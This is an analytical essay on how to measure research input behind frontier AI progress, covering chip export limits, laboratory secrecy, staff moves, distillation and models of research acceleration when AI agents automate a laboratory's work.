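Chinese researchers have far fewer chips to work with than American researchers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese laboratories can use more than this share, because some rent chips in other countries. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

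A new American rule could restrict that access. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

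Suppose the rule halved the computing power of Chinese laboratories. A headcount would stay the same, since the same people would still be working at the same companies. But if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the laboratories' effort would fall by 37%. In the earlier table of weights, Chinese laboratories supplied 300 of the 2,550 units of input behind one frontier laboratory's progress. They would now supply about 190, a one-time fall of about 4% in the frontier laboratory's total input.

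The loss could be smaller if Chinese companies can replace chips with people, but Whitfill and Wu's results conflict on this. One version of their model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means laboratories can easily substitute researchers for computing power. In the other version, where useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers could not make up for the missing experiments.

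A shortage of chips may also shift Chinese research towards saving computing power. Stanford HAI finds that many Chinese developers already prioritise computationally efficient models, and Epoch AI argues that the shortage encourages laboratories to try riskier ideas. The rule could therefore reduce the total amount of Chinese research but make a larger share of it relevant to A. But Chinese laboratories would find it harder to test ideas that need large experiments, so American laboratories would have to do more of that testing themselves before using the ideas.

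## Secrecy after 2020 and the ideas that still get out

DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish many of their methods, as the leading American laboratories used to. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (May 2020) and GPT-4 report (March 2023) show how much its publishing has changed.

| | GPT-3 paper | GPT-4 report |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters in 96 layers | Not given |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens, with the share from each source | Public and licensed data, no amounts |
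| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 operations | Not given |
| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate and schedule | Not given |

A common rule of thumb, which Mertens and colleagues use, estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 3.15 × 10^23 floating-point operations, almost exactly OpenAI's own figure. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same estimate for GPT-4 from the report, so secrecy makes efficiency, as well as research input, harder to measure.

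OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the secrecy. It still revealed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Rivals learned that such forecasts can work, but not how to build the model. The change was less abrupt than it looks in the table, since OpenAI had already kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model.

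### Fewer papers and fewer details

Google DeepMind later introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to a Financial Times report based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists and relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that generative AI papers DeepMind considers "strategic" now wait six months before publication, and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserves to be published. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

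A Stanford-led group of researchers grades the main AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a fall to 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

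The three averages are not strictly comparable. In 2024 companies could submit previously unpublished information, which probably explains part of the rise. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages of its data workers, also have little to do with research methods. But training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about, and outsiders need both to reproduce a result or measure A.

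Paper counts are harder to interpret. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides the credit for joint papers and attributes 969 papers to Google DeepMind, 369 to Microsoft, 64 to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic include research posts on their websites. The five companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations.

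Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. DeepMind's shift towards product work on its Gemini models may explain part of that fall. Total paper counts also hide changes in subject. A laboratory that published ten more papers on safety and five fewer on pretraining would appear more open, although its rivals would learn less about efficiency.

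Stanford HAI reports that by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. The top AI start-ups barely publish their research, according to an article in Science that the blog Roughly Daily cites.

Meta had been the main American exception because it released the weights of its Llama models. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported in April that Meta's Muse Spark model is closed. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models. Meta's choice also matters for measurement because Epoch AI's efficiency estimate and Barnett's list of innovations both rely partly on Llama models.

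Outside evaluators could publish some of what the companies leave out. But Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because the companies worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

### Closed laboratories can still read

When a laboratory stops publishing, its ideas reach fewer people, but it can still use other researchers' papers. Epoch AI notes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature.

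Suppose three laboratories have 1,000 researchers each, and each learns enough from its rivals' papers that a rival's researcher counts as half of one of its own. Each laboratory then has a research input of 1,000 + 0.5 × 2,000, or 2,000. If one stops publishing, and its researchers then count for only 0.2 each at the other two, the input of those two falls to 1,700, while the one that stopped publishing keeps its 2,000. If all three stop publishing, each has 1,400.

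A laboratory that stops sharing its research loses no input and gains an advantage over its rivals, but when all three stop, they end up with 30% less input than when they shared. Most of the loss comes from duplicated work. For example, one team spends three months finding a way to filter training data that a rival has already used for a year, and a third team starts looking for it soon afterwards.

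A headcount leaves out this loss. If the three laboratories' staff grow by 0.85 log points a year and the change from sharing to secrecy takes two years, each laboratory's effective input grows by only 0.67 a year during those two years. With efficiency growing by 1.1, r is then 1.6, not the 1.3 calculated from headcount.

The exponent λ allows for duplication, but a constant λ cannot account for duplication becoming more common at a given number of researchers. In the data, more researchers would each produce less progress, which looks the same as ideas getting harder to find. An analyst who ignored the change would estimate β too high and r too low.

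Academics can still read about GPT-3's design, but they have to guess at the methods behind today's leading models. They may spend a year improving on a method that the laboratories have privately abandoned.

### Staff moves

People who change jobs take knowledge with them, even if they take no documents. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. About a fifth of all leavers specialised in language models or models that also handle images and sound.

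In mid-2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer and of mixture-of-experts layers, left Google for OpenAI. A single move like his could pass on more knowledge than dozens of ordinary ones, a difference that headcounts don't measure.

Secrecy may encourage people to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with tighter publication rules, which may have made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish. But current and former staff interviewed by Nolan also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public.

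Employers can slow the spread of ideas through job moves. DeepMind made some senior researchers take up to a year of paid leave before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). If efficiency triples every year, a researcher who waits a full year arrives without knowing the methods behind the latest threefold gain. But the researcher still knows which earlier experiments failed, which could save the new employer months of work.

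Staff moves probably spread ideas among the leading laboratories more than to anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some people do leave for smaller companies, including OpenAI staff who went to Mistral. A series that pools researchers at the frontier laboratories already includes most of the people who pass on ideas this way and most of those who receive them.

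### Learning from a released model

A released product shows that something is possible, which can persuade other teams to put much more effort into the same problem. In late 2020, for example, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders learned its general design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. DeepMind's full paper appeared on the same day as the team's own, so it could not have helped them.

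RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 on a standard measure compared with about 90, though the academics may have used only half as much computing power. Capable outsiders starting from an outline therefore took seven months to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

Rivals can also train on a released model's outputs. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models this way, using 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) from R1. The best, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 62.1% compared with 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

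In that case DeepSeek was copying its own model, but companies can also collect a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from Claude. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to make its smaller models.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks. A company that trained on Claude's answers would get a better model without learning Anthropic's data mixture or optimiser, and would probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a strong reasoning model. Distillation therefore improves a company's efficiency much more than its ability to contribute new methods.

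Informal talk is the hardest channel to measure. Epoch AI passes on a story that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the story is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the work already, so the announcement may have mattered less than it seems.

Rivals can learn from a model's behaviour and outputs only if the company releases it. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest models could be released safely. If the companies keep such models to themselves, rivals will have to rely on recruits and rumours to learn about them.

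### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the most clearly dated case of a method spreading after its inventor kept the details secret. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that performance improved with more training and more time to think. It showed a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but otherwise hid the full reasoning from users, and it did not publish the training method.

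DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with open weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. The method was therefore secret for a little over four months, at least in the sense that no other group had published a working method for training a model of similar strength.

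R1 did not quite match o1 on every set of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined several benchmarks and found R1 about 12 points behind on a 100-point scale. By their measure, open models did not catch up until R1 was updated in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

Neither figure measures the delay that secrecy caused. If OpenAI had published its recipe on release day, DeepSeek would still have needed time to write the code and train a model. Part of the work also came before o1, since DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024. On the other hand, DeepSeek's paper describes two approaches to reasoning that failed, which DeepSeek could have skipped if OpenAI had already tried them and said so.

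The four-month public delay also leaves out the time between a discovery and its release. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If OpenAI had held o1 back for as long, DeepSeek would have been almost a year behind OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares this delay with one earlier and two later cases from the same analysis:

| Leading model | First open model to match it | Delay |
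|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, 2026 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, 2026 | 6 months |

Each row uses benchmarks from its own period, and a developer can train specifically for well-known tests. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

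Followers caught up faster as American laboratories published less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had depended mainly on those publications. The faster catch-up could come from the followers' own research, but it could also come from more distillation, since a stronger model gives better answers to copy. Open models now take about six months to match a new leader, which is as long as DeepMind's embargo, so some of its papers may describe methods that rivals have already worked out.

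Mertens and colleagues also found large shared gains during the years of secrecy, including an 11-fold gain on competition mathematics. Either useful methods were getting out, or several groups were thinking of them at once.

### What a delay does to the weight

As with academic research, a delay reduces the weight of a rival's research. If that research grows by 0.85 log points a year and reaches a laboratory d years late, its weight is e^(−0.85d) times what it would be without the delay. A delay of 130 days leaves 74% of the weight, and a delay of eight and a half months leaves 55%. Adding GPT-4's 218-day wait to the 130 days leaves 44%.

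A constant delay lowers the weight once and has no effect on growth after that, but the weight keeps falling if the delay gets longer. If the delay lengthened by three months every year, the weight would fall by about 0.21 log points a year.

Delay matters much less for slow-growing groups. If academic research grows by 0.15 a year, the same increase in delay lowers its weight by only 0.04. The delays in the table are for ideas passing from the leaders to their followers. They are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic picks up an idea from a university, since laboratories can read a new paper immediately.

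Academics' share of frontier progress could also fall because laboratories keep better methods private, even if academics remain as productive as before and laboratories read their papers immediately. Suppose a university group finds an optimiser that is 1.2 times as efficient as the best published one. A few years ago, a laboratory using the published optimiser would have gained 20% in efficiency by switching. If the laboratory now has a private optimiser that is 1.3 times as efficient as the published one, the university's result doesn't help it unless the two methods can be combined.

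### Putting a falling weight into the input series

When w changes, the effective input from outside, w · U, grows at the rate g_U + g_w, where g_w is the growth rate of the weight. Total input growth becomes

g_I = s · g_L + (1 − s) · (g_U + g_w)

In the illustrative example of 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders, a constant weight of 0.1 gives input growth of 0.31 and an r of 3.5. If the weight instead falls by 0.2 log points a year, or about 18%, the outsiders' effective input shrinks by 0.05, even though the number of outsiders still grows by 0.15. Total input then grows by 0.23 × 0.85 − 0.77 × 0.05, or 0.16, and r is about 7.

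Secrecy doubles the returns to research in this calculation because efficiency growth is held at 1.1 while input grows half as fast, so each doubling of input must have achieved more. In practice, losing outside ideas would probably slow efficiency growth too. If that growth dropped to 0.8, r would be about 5.

The effect does not last, because the laboratories soon supply most of the input:

| Years after the weight starts to fall | Input growth, constant weight | r | Input growth, falling weight | r |
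|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 1.6 |

After two years the order reverses, and r is lower with the falling weight, because outsiders have become a smaller part of the total and slow its growth less. Averaged over all three years, r is 2.6 with a falling weight and 2.3 with a constant one. A study of several years would therefore find a much smaller effect than the jump from 3.5 to 7 at the start.

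The assumed fall of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the evidence does not settle whether w has fallen at all. In Barnett's list, the ratio of academic to company innovations from 2020 onwards is about a fifth of what it was before. If innovations from the two periods are about five years apart on average, the ratio fell by 0.33 log points a year.

But w measures credit per person, and the companies were hiring. If the number of laboratory staff grows faster than the number of academics, the academics' share of innovations will fall even if w stays the same. On these figures, w fell only if laboratory staff outgrew academics by less than 0.33 a year. If laboratory staff grew by 0.3 a year, OpenAI's average before 2023, and academics by 0.10, w fell by about 0.13 a year. At OpenAI's more recent growth rate of 0.85, w rose. The list has only seven academic innovations and omits the techniques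 that laboratories keep secret. Including those techniques would lower the academics' share further.

### Does secrecy favour the narrow count?

Someone who prefers to count only laboratory staff could argue that secrecy has settled the question. If outsiders no longer know the best methods, they can hardly improve on them, and a list of laboratory staff now more accurately describes who is advancing the frontier.

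That is right if the outsiders' weight is already very low. In the example, at a weight of 0.001, the 100,000 outsiders count as only 100 laboratory researchers. Even if the weight keeps falling by 0.2 a year, input grows by 0.82 and r is 1.3, the same as in the narrow count.

The argument fails while the weight is still falling from a significant level. The narrow count is accurate when the weight is low, but it can become less accurate for a year or two as the weight falls. At the start of the example, secrecy raises the correct r from 3.5 to 7, further from the narrow count's 1.3.

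It also fails if laboratories keep their own methods private but continue to use outsiders' ideas. If they still use 10% as much from each outsider as from each employee, w is still 0.1 and the narrow count is as wrong as before. Muon is some evidence of this, because outsiders developed it well after the laboratories had become secretive, though only the closed laboratories know whether they use it.

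Secrecy between laboratories also weakens the case for pooling their researchers. The more each laboratory works alone, the more its work repeats the others', so it makes less sense to add OpenAI's staff to Anthropic's. If nothing passed between the two companies, the best narrow count for OpenAI would include only its own staff and be matched with the efficiency of its own models. The same secrecy that would make this count most accurate would also make it hardest for outsiders to check, because it makes the models harder to measure.

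### Two periods and one definition

Between 2012 and 2020, ideas moved freely in both directions. Google built the transformer partly on university research and published it, and OpenAI then built GPT-3 on it. A narrow count for those years would attribute much of the field's progress to a few small teams, and their rapid growth would lower r. Counting authors and papers is more reasonable for that period, as long as the papers are on the right subject.

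Applying the same broad measure to the years since 2023 would assume that new authors are as likely to improve the leading models as they were in 2017. New authors now may not know what methods the leading models use, and they usually cannot test ideas at the same scale.

Changing the definition partway through a series creates its own error. If the series counted 13,000 effective researchers in the illustrative example's first year and only the 7,000 laboratory staff in the next, research input would appear to fall by 46% even though both groups grew. An analyst can avoid this false drop by calculating each year's growth under one definition and then linking the growth rates. However, this method also removes any real loss of outside input, because each link applies the same weight to both years.

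Using a separate weight for each year would handle both problems in principle, but nobody has the data to estimate those weights. It is more practical to estimate r separately for the open years and the secretive years, with a range of weights for each. The efficiency gain and the research input should then come from the same period. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine an efficiency gain mostly from the open years with research growth from the secretive ones.

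## Counting researchers when one laboratory automates its research

Estimates of r are based on years in which frontier laboratories and outside researchers both expanded. People mostly use them to predict what would happen if AI systems took over the research at one laboratory and multiplied its research labour within months, while research elsewhere continued much as before. The outside research that helped produce the historical gains would then no longer grow as fast as the laboratory's own.

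Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. But those values of r come from counting papers across whole fields, so they measure the effect of everybody's research growing together.

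For one laboratory, what matters is how much its own labour adds to total research input. Suppose its software becomes 1% more efficient, so it can run 1% more automated researchers on the same chips, while outside research stays the same. If that extra labour raises total input by s%, the pace of progress rises by λ · s% and the growing difficulty of research lowers it by β%. Progress accelerates only if λ · s is larger than β, which means

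s · r > 1

The return to the laboratory's own labour is s · r. It equals r under a narrow count, which sets s to 1, and is smaller than r under a broad count.

### Substitutes and complements

In the sum I = L + 0.1U, inside and outside research are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other. In the usual example of 3,000 laboratory researchers and 100,000 outsiders, r is 3.5. But the laboratory supplies only 23% of the input at first, so the return to its own labour is 0.8, too low for progress to accelerate. That return passes 1 when the laboratory has the equivalent of about 4,000 researchers. With a million, the laboratory supplies 99% of the input and the return is almost the full 3.5.

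Outside research could instead be something the laboratory needs and cannot replace. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the two kinds of research together:

I = L^a · U^(1−a)

A 1% increase in the laboratory's labour now raises total input by a%, however large the laboratory becomes. If a is 0.5, total input grows by 0.5, the average of the laboratory's growth of 0.85 and the outsiders' growth of 0.15. Efficiency grows by 1.1, so r is 1.1 / 0.5, or 2.2. The return to the laboratory's own labour is half of r, or 1.1.

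This is less than the 1.3 from the narrow count. Written in terms of growth rates, the return to the laboratory's own labour is

a · r = g_A / (g_L + ((1 − a)/a) · g_U)

Using the narrow count leaves out the second term in the denominator, and so attributes to laboratory staff gains that growing outside research helped to produce. Counting outsiders raises r by 70% in this example but lowers the return to the laboratory's own labour by 15%. If outsiders' exponent, 1 − a, were above about 0.63, that return would fall below 1. Halving Chan and colleagues' range for r in the same way gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1.

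Economists often reserve the word "complements" for inputs that are harder to substitute for each other than those in the multiplied formula. Suppose the two kinds of research start with equal shares and are half as easy to substitute for each other as in that formula. A laboratory with ten times the labour would then have only 1.8 times its original research input, and no amount of extra labour could raise that input to more than twice its original level.

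| How the research combines | r | Return to own labour, 3,000 researchers | 30,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff only | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Substitutes | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Complements, a = 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stronger complements | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Under 0.01 |

A broad count can therefore raise r without a proportional increase in the likelihood of an explosion at one laboratory. Whether that likelihood increases at all depends on how easily the laboratory could replace outside research.

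Near-simultaneous discoveries are evidence that automated researchers could substitute for outside researchers. If three groups found the same activation function within about a year, a large automated workforce could probably have found it too. But the agents that Prime Intellect ran in the GPT-2 contest needed human records for new ideas, which suggests that outside work still complemented automated research in 2026. This could change as AI gets better at choosing problems.

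Tadepalli models a similar limit inside a laboratory, where people must do the tasks that AI cannot. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most 6-fold if people still did half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they still did a tenth. Research that only outsiders could do would limit a laboratory in the same way.

Automation could also raise w for a while by increasing a laboratory's absorptive capacity, since agents could test published ideas that staff have no time to try. Once the agents had cleared that backlog, the laboratory would again depend on how fast new ideas appeared.

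### Research groups that feed one another

The outside world would also advance if it could use the laboratory's discoveries. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model innovation as a network of sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in others. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can help programmers test software.

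The strength of each link in the model is an entry in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than one. This number is the factor by which a small improvement eventually grows each time its effects pass through the network. According to Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation.

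The same method works for a laboratory and the outside field. In this invented example, both have fully automated their research on a fixed stock of chips. The table shows how much each group's efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research effort at the laboratory or outside it.

| Group that benefits | 1% more effort at the laboratory | 1% more effort outside |
|---|---|---|
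| Laboratory | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Outside field | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Suppose the laboratory becomes 1% more efficient. If only its own research responds, the next gains are 0.8%, 0.64% and 0.51%, and progress fizzles. If the outside field responds too, the first round raises the laboratory's efficiency by 0.8% and the outside field's by 0.5%. In the second round the laboratory gains 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.84%. Its next two gains are 0.95% and 1.10%, and each later gain is about 1.16 times the one before. This ratio is the dominant eigenvalue. Because it exceeds 1, the two groups together have an explosion that neither could have alone.

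A broad count that measured the laboratory's returns perfectly would give an r of 1.2 here, the sum of the first row. That is close to correct if both groups automate their research, but if only the laboratory does, the relevant figure is 0.8.

Sharing also matters in this example. If the laboratory became more secretive and the outside field's gain from its research fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.92 and progress would slow down in both groups. The same slowdown would happen, to varying degrees, at any gain below 0.2%.

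### AI agents as part of the research input

AI agents already do part of the research at the leading laboratories, so staff numbers no longer measure all of the labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain in productivity.

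In September Anthropic published an index covering all its AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI did. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

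An index of 26% does not mean AI supplies 26% of research input. The tasks people still lead may matter more than the average task, and agents may do more work on a task than people would have bothered to do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures agents' running time. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. Before June, their total running time was below the staff's working time. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

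Agents therefore need a weight, just as outside researchers do. An Anthropic experiment gives a crude estimate. Two researchers spent about a week on an AI safety problem and closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. If the two researchers worked 80 hours in total, an agent closed about 0.4 times as much of the gap per hour as a researcher did. At that weight, 3.1 agent-days for each human researcher-day would count as another 1.3 researcher-days. But the problem suited agents because it had a clear score, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

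Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, starts from the eightfold increase in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI has not sped up the rest of the work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This is the earlier multiplicative formula, with coding and other work in place of inside and outside research. The answer barely changes if the two kinds of work are closer substitutes or stronger complements, because researchers' choices about how much code to write already reflect how useful it is. But AI code may be longer than human code that does the same job, and some of it is barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

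If output per researcher rose 2.5-fold over roughly a year and a half, agents added about 0.61 log points a year to the laboratory's labour growth. With staff growing by 0.85 log points a year, total labour grew by 1.46, so a headcount would miss about 40% of the growth.

The effect on r also depends on how much faster efficiency grew. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. These figures measure improvement on well-defined tasks, but suppose that efficiency growth sped up by the same factor:

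| Labour counted | Growth | r if efficiency growth stays at 1.1 | r if 1.4 times as fast | r if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Staff and agents | 1.46 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

Leaving out the agents makes r 1.7 times as high in every column. Counting only people on the payroll would make the results of automation look like an increase in the productivity of human research.

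The bias is smaller if research input includes computing power. Kwa cites a rule in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55, so labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace would take about a fivefold rise in labour, and suggests that a statement by Anthropic could imply about a 40-fold rise. The extra 0.61 from agents would add 0.34 to total input growth under the rule Kwa cites, but only about 0.11 if doubling the pace takes a 40-fold rise. An analyst who uses spending data also needs to avoid counting the agents twice, as extra labour and as the computing power that runs them.

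Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks rivals could still learn a good deal from its research.

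### If outsiders get the same models

Outside researchers can use AI agents too, so their growth need not stay at 0.15. If they had the laboratory's models from the start and enough chips to run them, their automated labour would grow along with the laboratory's, and the full r would apply (3.5 with substitutes or 2.2 with complements). If they never got the models, only the return to the laboratory's own labour would matter.

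With today's partial automation, the difference is smaller but still noticeable. The next table shows how much the laboratory's total research input would grow in one year, assuming that agents add 0.61 log points a year to the labour of anyone who has the models.

| When outsiders get the models | Substitutes | Complements, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| After six months | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
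| Never | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |

A laboratory that keeps its models private loses some useful outside research. It also gives up revenue, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as part of another feedback loop because it can pay for more chips. In return, the laboratory gains a larger lead over its rivals.

Outsiders currently get most models late because, as Chan and colleagues note, laboratories use new systems internally first. Among released models, Stanford HAI finds that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026 on a ranking based on human votes, up from 0.5% in August 2024. An academic who relies on open weights would therefore have fallen further behind.

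Price limits access even after public release. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of computing power a day on agents, at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so a public release would change little for them.

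A fixed delay would matter more if progress accelerated. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year, outsiders who get each model six months late work with AI that is 1.7 times less efficient than the laboratory's. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would leave them with AI about 245 times less efficient. Their research would then add little to the laboratory's unless it included something the laboratory's own AI could not do.
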